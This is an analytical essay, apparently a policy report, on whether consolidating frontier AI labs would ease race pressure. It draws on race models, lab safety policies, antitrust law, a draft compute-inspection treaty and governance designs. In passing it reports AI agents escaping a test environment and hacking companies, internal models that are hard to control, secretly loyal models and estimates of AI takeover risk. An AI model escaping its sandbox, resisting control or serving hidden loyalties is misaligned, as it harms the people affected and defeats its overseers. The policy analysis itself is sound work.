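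The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops all its precautions adds ten times as much to its score as the greatest possible skill would. If µ is 10, dropping them helps the team little.

If two teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains s × e × ε ÷ µ. But it also loses ε ÷ 2, because disaster becomes more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ ÷ (2e), and neither team then has a reason to change its safety level. If µ and e both equal 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

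With n teams, each wins only one time in n, so the cost of the cut falls to ε ÷ n and

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. A team in a crowded race has less to lose from its own recklessness, because it would probably have lost anyway. If µ is 2 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 60% with five teams, 50% with four, 33% with three and zero with two. Each merger therefore reduces the danger by more than the one before. Enmity and the number of teams matter only through their product, so lowering enmity among five teams from 1 to 0.8 helps as much as removing one of them.

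### When another team adds to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x ÷ k, where k = e × n − e + 1

again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risks, but the most capable team still wins. If every team knows everyone's capability, only the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ, matters:

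s = Δ ÷ e

A leader that is far enough ahead can afford complete safety. Averaging over all possible winners gives the chance of disaster:

own capability known: 1 − nµ ÷ ((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, otherwise kⁿ ÷ ((n + 1)µⁿ)

all capabilities known: 1 − µ ÷ (e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is above e

The table applies these formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
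|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams never reduces the danger when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or when they know everybody's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can help, because a disaster then requires the winner to have low capability, which is less likely with more teams. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two when µ passes about 3.8, but by then the risk is only about 5%. Where the danger is large, mergers reduce it in the model.

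The model is less useful for judging a monopoly, because it assumes that the only drawback of safety precautions is the risk of losing to a rival. A team with no rivals therefore chooses complete safety, and the danger disappears. A real monopolist might still hurry to earn revenue or misjudge how dangerous its system is.

### If a small lead does not decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even a tiny advantage guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let a lead make victory more likely without making it certain. How much more likely depends on a number m, the decisiveness of the race. One common function of this type is

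chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 73% if m is 10, and over 99% if m is 50.

More decisive races were at least as dangerous as less decisive ones for most settings of the model. Decisiveness also determines whether teams should know about each other's progress. Teams cut corners when they discover that they are close and relax when they discover that they are far apart. Armstrong and colleagues had found that public knowledge of capabilities is often more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only in highly decisive races, and that public knowledge often makes other races safer.

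They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because weaker teams neglect safety more and partly because each team relies on the other's care. But their model has only two teams, so it cannot be used to test what happens when five teams become four.

Because no AI lab has yet taken the whole market, race pressure in 2026 should be weaker than Armstrong and colleagues' formulas suggest.

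*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more competitors shifts resources towards speed, even though total resources stay fixed. It also cites Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), who studied compute prices and safety subsidies. They found that when competitors are alike, higher compute prices make a race safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

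Suppose performance rises in proportion to compute and safety rises with its square root. If budgets stay the same, halving the price of compute doubles performance but raises safety by only 41%, while doubling the price halves performance and lowers safety by 29%. So a consolidation that makes compute cheaper could increase performance more than safety, even though it removes a rival.

### Races with many rounds

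In evolutionary models, teams race over many steps, and strategies that earn more spread as other teams copy them. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which safe teams move at speed 1 and take precautions that lower their payoff at every step, while unsafe teams skip the precautions and move faster. Only the unsafe team bears the risk it creates, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster hurts everyone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar game in which competitors also divide the income from the AI market according to their speed.

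A simple version shows how much a final prize matters. Suppose the market pays 4 units a round, precautions cost each safe team 0.2 a round, and an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Two safe teams earn 1.8 each per round. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes 60% of the market, or 2.4, so a 25% risk of losing everything is enough to deter it. If there is also a prize for finishing first, worth 10 units for every round that a safe team needs to finish, two safe teams share it and average 6.8 each per round. An unsafe team facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time a safe team needs and averages 17.4 per round, so only a risk above 61% deters it.

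*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. If the danger is low enough, they race and cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Higher danger, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all favour restraint. The firms can hold back without merging, but only if they see the danger as large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

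The models' conclusions depend to different degrees on the winner taking everything. The warning against sharing information applies only if a tiny lead can decide the race. Extra teams add danger whenever winning is better than losing, though the danger shrinks as that gap narrows and disappears when there is no gap (e = 0). Enmity raises the risk both in Armstrong and colleagues' model and in Emery and colleagues' model, where a lead is less decisive.

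How safely people develop AI may also depend on their position in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in an experimental race led to less safe development. If real labs behave the same way, a merger between leading labs could make the other labs more reckless by putting them further behind.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

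The leading labs have published policies on which safeguards a dangerous model needs, and some make exceptions for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

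Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor was already creating a serious danger, it would add little to that danger by lowering its own safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. It still planned to delay development if necessary while it had a significant lead. This plan is close to the rule s = Δ ÷ e, in which a leader is as careful as its lead allows.

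Such conditions can also make labs more cautious. Lawfare quotes a leading lab that expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. When each lab's caution depends on the others, one careless lab can loosen everyone's standards, and a reliable agreement could tighten them. The clauses show that labs expect race pressure, but not that any lab has used such a clause to weaken a safeguard.

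Anthropic's dispute with the American Defense Department shows how a competitor can make a company's refusal less effective by supplying the customer instead. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused its terms. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

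### Labs that slowed down anyway

Labs have also held back without waiting for their rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the lab to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

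In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A lab that thought only about winning would not have slowed down while its main rival continued. But the delay was short, and by early September OpenAI was preparing a broad release of Astra, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

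*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that by November many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

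OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources are anonymous, but there are many of them, and the companies' replies do not contradict their main concern.

Holding back a release does not necessarily slow the race, because a lab can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an unreleased model heavily for coding and for generating data. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

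Employees blame competition for some of the risk. In September 2026 an AI researcher named Marks said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). A merger would remove the fear of rivals that joined it, but not the fear of other rivals or the commercial pressure.

### Competition that raises safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also produce a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when a recruit chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked the recruit to explain this to the companies they had turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Other labs can also adopt published safety methods, and customers may prefer a developer they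 trust.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an analysis of plans to centralise the development of human-level AI, argues that competitors have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025. A merged lab could run the same tests, but it would lose the commercial reason to publicise failures.

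There is some evidence that AI companies imitate each other's safety commitments. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same. The timing fits a race to the top, although the Hugging Face hack had given both companies another reason to act.

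Not every company has copied the leaders' safety practices. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received much higher safety grades than the rest, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and that the gap is widening. If competition reliably raised standards, the gap should have narrowed. The pattern is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weaker teams take more risks, though companies' attitudes to safety could also explain it.

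Customers can push developers to be more or less careful about safety. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its models after complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Customers notice immediately when a model refuses a legitimate request, but they can rarely tell whether its developer has tested it for deception. Competition therefore probably does more to improve the kinds of safety that customers can see.

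Amodei admits that a race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy makes others race on capability as well as safety. He thinks the "top" Anthropic is aiming for is still far too low, in which case the safety gains would not justify the capability race.

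### Merging at home and racing abroad

A merger of American labs would end the race between them but not the race with China. In principle, a longer lead lets a country slow down at the most dangerous stage. Forethought argues that a merger might not bring this benefit, because a merged project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and pausing would be politically difficult if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China.

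China might also consolidate. If compute grows fourfold a year, merging labs would gain the United States 11 months and China 14, according to the earlier estimates. If the United States started six months ahead and both countries merged their labs, its lead would shrink to three months, leaving it less room for caution.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing the number of teams can increase the risk of disaster if enmity between them rises, as it may when six labs merge into two national projects. If µ is 1 and the teams have no information, six labs with an enmity of 0.5 face a 67% risk, and merging them into two projects with an enmity of 1 lowers it to 50%. But if the labs' enmity is only 0.25, their risk is 33%, and the same merger raises it to 50%. The merger increases the risk whenever the labs' initial enmity is below one-third.

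The Manhattan Project raced even though it had no domestic competitor. Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. Emery and colleagues attribute the government's haste partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. According to an account they cite, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

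Teams inside one project can compete too, as Los Alamos and Livermore did. If managers give more chips to whichever team shows the best results, each team has a reason to hurry its tests. The managers can change that incentive more easily than they could a rival company's, but only if they notice it.

A merger of AI labs in one country would not control projects in other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects can match the leading labs today.

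In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the common view that rival states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does. They object that a state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race, so racing may not be in the state's interest. Other states could see a national merger as a decision to race, even if the country itself sees it as defensive.

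The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model with four outcomes. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as more harmful, not when its supply of chips falls. By that reasoning, sharing evidence of danger with China could improve safety more than a larger American project.

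So far the two governments have mostly talked about winning. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal for pacing development an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude it from global governance. The two governments did take one practical step that month by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

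### Cooperation short of a merger

Labs can reduce race pressure without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways to collaborate, including joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared compute for safety work, common standards and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Several large companies already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

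OpenAI made the most ambitious promise. Its charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The charter doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies. The promise was still in the charter when Felstead quoted it in November 2025, and a year later OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic for customers, chips and investors.

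Sharing the prize could work even if nobody leaves the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model as background for a promise to share exceptionally large profits from AI. Take the example with two uninformed teams and µ and e equal to 1, and let the winner give the loser a share w of the prize. Repeating the calculation gives

s = (1 − w) ÷ (2 × (1 − 2w))

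If the winner shares nothing, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects to gain 0.25. If the winner gives the other team a quarter of the winnings, safety rises to 0.75 and each team's expected gain to 0.375. If the winner gives a third, both teams choose complete safety and each expects to gain 0.5. Promising to share raises both teams' expected gains because the greater chance of success outweighs the winner's smaller share. This works only if each team trusts the other to keep its promise.

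Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) begins with embedded evaluators, who could check whether a company keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research.

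The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, addresses only part of the pressure to neglect safety. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside evaluation and oversight by a board committee, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They will also meet to establish standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and its four main commitments concern controls and audits, not the speed of development.

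### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

Under American antitrust law, agreements between competitors to produce less are highly suspect because they normally harm customers. A joint pause is such an agreement, whatever its motive. Courts condemn some agreements automatically and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. In March 2026 Lawfare published a proposal for official guidance stating that good-faith safety research falls under the rule of reason.

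In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, raised a similar objection, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the labs were already discussing safety and didn't need a waiver.

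They may both be right, because they were asking for slightly different things. Since 2014, officials have accepted that companies may share technical information about cyber threats, and they could treat reports of dangerous AI behaviour similarly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this precedent does not settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier lab with a specific concern, and the department has a procedure for reviewing proposed collaborations in advance.

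Private lawsuits are another risk. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Even if the suit fails, it gives executives a reason to avoid discussing a pause. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

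The law could therefore push labs to merge, which is a more drastic solution than agreeing on a pace. A merged company can set one pace without making an agreement between competitors. Regulators might block the merger, but if they allowed it, the two labs would stop competing on price and quality as well as speed. A supervised agreement on pace would leave customers with several suppliers, and governments could let it expire if the danger passed.

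## Inspection, security and power under a single holder

An agreement to slow AI down works only if someone can check that nobody is breaking it. Checking is easier when the chips are in a few large buildings, because inspectors have fewer places to find, count and, if necessary, shut down. But concentration can also help a saboteur, or a government that wants to control AI for its own ends.

### Fewer sites to find and count

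About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The number of sites inspectors would have to visit depends on how many chips each holds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assesses how hard it would be to find sites of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents per site | Sites needed for 16 million | How hard a site is to find (Scher and colleagues) |
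|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 160 | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | Intelligence services can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Over 160,000 | Possibly quite difficult |

The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. With the same staffing, 160 data centres would need 320 inspectors and 16,000 would need 32,000.

### A draft treaty for gathering chips

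The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for such a halt, which could last decades. The United States and China would lead it, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs the inspections.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval.

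To enforce these limits, each country would take the following steps:

1. Within 120 days, it finds every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents and places it in a declared facility.
2. By the same deadline, it hands over a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers, connections and, where possible, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
3. It gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction.
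4. It accepts continuous checks on how the chips are used. Inspectors may install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun jobs to see whether operators described them truthfully. If inspectors cannot rule out forbidden training, the operator must switch the chips off.

The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

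A treaty could gain most of the benefits of inspection without merging labs or giving all the chips to a single owner. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The treaty's drafters also worry that, if chips are gathered together, a government that expelled the inspectors would have large clusters ready to use. A site with 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit, in 12 days. Other countries would have to react within that time. Scher and colleagues argue that gathered chips are easier to watch and disable, which should discourage cheating, but they admit that destroying the chips would give everyone a much longer warning.

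The treaty's council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so if the United States and China are its only members, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have satellites, spies and informants to monitor the other, but the treaty would then rely heavily on intelligence agencies when inspectors were most needed.

### How dispersed training weakens inspection

A treaty that targets large clusters is much less effective if small clusters can train a large model together. For example, a developer could hide 100 groups of 16 H100s in different buildings. The groups would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week if they worked as efficiently as one cluster, or in about two weeks at half that efficiency.

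The draft treats chips as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 Gbit/s, but Google has trained a model across four regions on links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The draft also counts chips that work together on one job as a cluster, however slow their links are. A hidden training run over slow links would therefore still be illegal, but inspectors would have trouble noticing it.

Scher and colleagues' draft therefore adds two further limits. The first caps the memory of any group of undeclared chips at 1,280 gigabytes, the equivalent of 16 H100s. If training takes 16 bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb, each group can hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters during training. The second bans research on training methods that would let developers work outside the declared sites.

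The treaty also restricts research on better training methods in general, because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this compute falls to a third of its previous level each year. To keep the same protection, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and to fewer than 2 after two. Inspectors would soon be looking for single machines in people's homes. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. Without the ban, gathering the chips would provide only a few years of protection.

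Other proposals use the chips themselves for monitoring. Under the plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), hardware reports computation to both the chips' custodians and an international agency, which can lower the limit on computation if algorithms improve. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes checking a chip's location by sending it a cryptographic puzzle and timing the reply, which would arrive too late if someone had moved the chip from Europe to China.

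If such checks were reliable, chips could stay dispersed. Scher and colleagues estimate that mechanisms able to resist a determined government need another two to five years of development, followed by installation. Until then, they think the only workable options are to gather the chips or destroy them.

### One target or several

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the result of years of research without paying for it. Rose Hadshar and co-authors at Forethought expect a single Western project to be harder to steal from than any one of several, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and closer government help. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and earlier. The number of some weak points grows with the number of employees and buildings rather than the number of projects, so a very large project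 might have more of them in total.

A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on which theft matters most. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of losing its best model in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one lab is robbed is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Suppose a single project has better defences but attracts so many more attacks that the chance of its model being stolen is 30%. A terrorist group that would be satisfied with any powerful model then has less chance of getting one, but a rival government that wants the leading lab's model has three times the chance it had before. Forethought likewise concludes that centralising is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing the best one.

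Strict security would also slow the work. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of the think tank RAND's five security levels, which is probably enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top two levels protect against a determined state. At government sites with that kind of security, people work in windowless rooms without their own phones, and investigators look into their finances and private lives. Some jobs are open only to citizens. If only one company adopted these rules, it would lose staff to its competitors, so Belfield expects companies to adopt them only if the government requires all of them to. A government could impose such a rule on five labs as well as on one, but it would have to pay for and supervise the security at each lab.

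The Manhattan Project shows that running a single secret programme does not guarantee security. Most of the American government did not know the project existed, but the Soviet Union did. It had several spies inside the project, of whom Klaus Fuchs was perhaps the most damaging.

Consolidation also spreads the effects of accidents. If five labs each serve a fifth of users, a hidden flaw in one lab's model affects 20% of users, and the rest can carry on. If every product is built on one model, the same flaw affects everyone, and customers have no sound alternative. Belfield, who favours a joint project, acknowledges that a single approach to training could have unintended consequences. A saboteur who damages the only large training site would also stop all the work there is.

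### The case against one Western project

Forethought considers what would change if the American government merged all the leading labs or shut down every project but one. It worries most about power, because a single project would have more resources than any lab has now and fewer outsiders able to expose its wrongdoing. Competitors currently have the expertise to notice if a model has been built to favour its developer, and a reason to publicise it. Without competitors, a small group could more easily make a model secretly loyal to them.

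Ordinary people and businesses might also get worse AI, because a lab without competitors can keep its best systems for itself without losing customers to a rival. A government can also work far more closely with one project than with five. This would give the project government resources, but the project and the government would become less able to check each other. Forethought thinks that, in the worst case, a few people could use the project to seize power permanently.

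The strength of this argument depends partly on how concentrated AI would become anyway. Forethought disputes the view that rising training costs make a single project inevitable. If AI earns $100 billion and each project costs $40 billion, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit, but three cannot. Rising costs may therefore limit the number of projects to a few rather than one. Government involvement doesn't require a merger either, since governments often work through several contractors.

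Forethought considers the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but tentatively guesses that it would be harmful, because the danger from concentrated power outweighs uncertain gains in safety and security. It says this guess could be wrong if regulation failed to restrain several competing labs, if a government could not secure them all, or if someone designed a single project with reliable limits on its power.

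Readers who prefer one project have attacked the assumption about security most directly. An attacker needs to find only the weakest lab, so strong defences at four labs do little good if the fifth is careless. More projects also mean more people who know the important methods and could sell or reveal them. This objection is convincing where all the labs have models that could cause a catastrophe. It matters less if the weakest lab is also a year or two behind. A government could also refuse to allow large numbers of chips to go to any lab that failed a security inspection.

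Another objection is that every project is a separate chance to build an AI that escapes human control. If each of five labs has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the total risk is 23%. But the labs use similar methods, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, the simple formula used for parallel research gives a total risk of about 14%. That is still nearly three times the risk from one lab, though a merged project could be more dangerous than one of the five labs because it would have more compute.

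One reader objected that it is misleading to compare the security of a merged project with that of five smaller projects on the same date, because the merged project might reach a dangerous level of ability sooner. If pooled compute brings that level forward by six months, the project has six months less to prepare its defences.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI, because who controls it matters only if somebody does. Suppose centralising cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%, and both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, centralising removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds 3. If the takeover risk starts at 40%, centralising removes 8 points and adds 3. Forethought puts the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and says it has not modelled this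 trade-off. A reader with a much higher estimate could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion about centralising.

### Designs that limit the holder's power

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of a large project without giving one group complete control. They differ in who makes decisions, who can refuse to take part and who can see what the project is doing.

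Belfield proposes that the American government, allied democracies and private companies form a partnership to buy the newest chips, build a cluster in the United States and train frontier models there. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get access according to what they contribute, though that programme is notorious for running late and over budget. In his own judgement, the partnership ranks above both private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

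The American government would make the final decisions. Allies and companies would have no formal vote, but they could complain or withdraw. Belfield thinks this would restrain Washington, because the Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines and Taiwan makes most of the chips. The threat to withdraw is strongest before the partners hand over their contributions. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

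Companies could also refuse to join the partnership. But in a later phase, chipmakers would sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time, so a company outside it would struggle to train a competitive model.

Belfield expected training clusters to become too expensive for almost any company, but this argument for a joint project has weakened since 2024. Private investors have so far been willing to pay. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Governments may still want a joint project for safety or political reasons.

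An international laboratory would give member states a say in its decisions. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries share machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone. Belfield describes three ways such a body could vote. Suppose there are ten members and the United States provides 70% of the money. If every member has one vote, the United States has 10% of the votes and can easily be outvoted. If decisions need everyone's consent, each member has a veto and the laboratory may do nothing. If each member gets 2% of the votes automatically and the other 80% are allocated by funding, the United States has 58% and can decide alone.

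Belfield doubts that the US government would accept a system in which others could outvote it. He also rules out including China, because the risk of spying would be too high. CERN's research has little military use, so rivals can share it much more safely.

Forethought suggests another design, in which a central project would be allowed only to train base models and test their safety, while several private companies adapted and sold them. Belfield compares a similar arrangement to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies many power stations, with inspectors watching both. A customer turned away by one seller could try another, and competition would keep prices down. But the central project would still decide which models exist, and it could cut off a seller that displeased it. Forethought warns that rules like these are easier to reverse than competition, because the project could survive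 without them.

Forethought leans towards keeping several projects and regulating them. Any training run that would produce a much more capable model could require approval from a central body. The government could also force the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If compute and methods together improve 11.3-fold a year, a tenfold gap equals about 11 months of progress, so this rule would limit the leader to a head start of roughly that length. More organisations would then hold powerful weights, which would make the weights easier to steal.

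| Design | Who decides | Who can refuse | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | The American government, after consulting its partners | Allies and companies, by withdrawing | Partners and possibly an international agency |
| International laboratory | Member states, by vote | Every member if decisions need consent, otherwise only by leaving | Member states and the laboratory's own inspectors |
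| One trainer, many sellers | The trainer decides what to build, the sellers what to offer | Sellers can refuse customers, and the trainer can refuse sellers | A government or outside agency, at both levels |
| A few regulated projects | Each company, within limits set by regulators | Companies can refuse customers, and regulators can refuse training runs | Regulators, outside evaluators and, to some extent, competitors |

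Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. This would give each party a veto that the project's managers could not simply overrule, but engineers would first have to make the mechanism secure enough that the chips' owner could not bypass it. Without such a mechanism, a partner's main leverage is its ability to leave, which works only if the project still needs something from that partner.

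### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the American Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tested how much a supplier's right to refuse matters when a government has several suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

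That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

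At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from the department and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

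Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and banned contractors from using it in their work for the department. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks.

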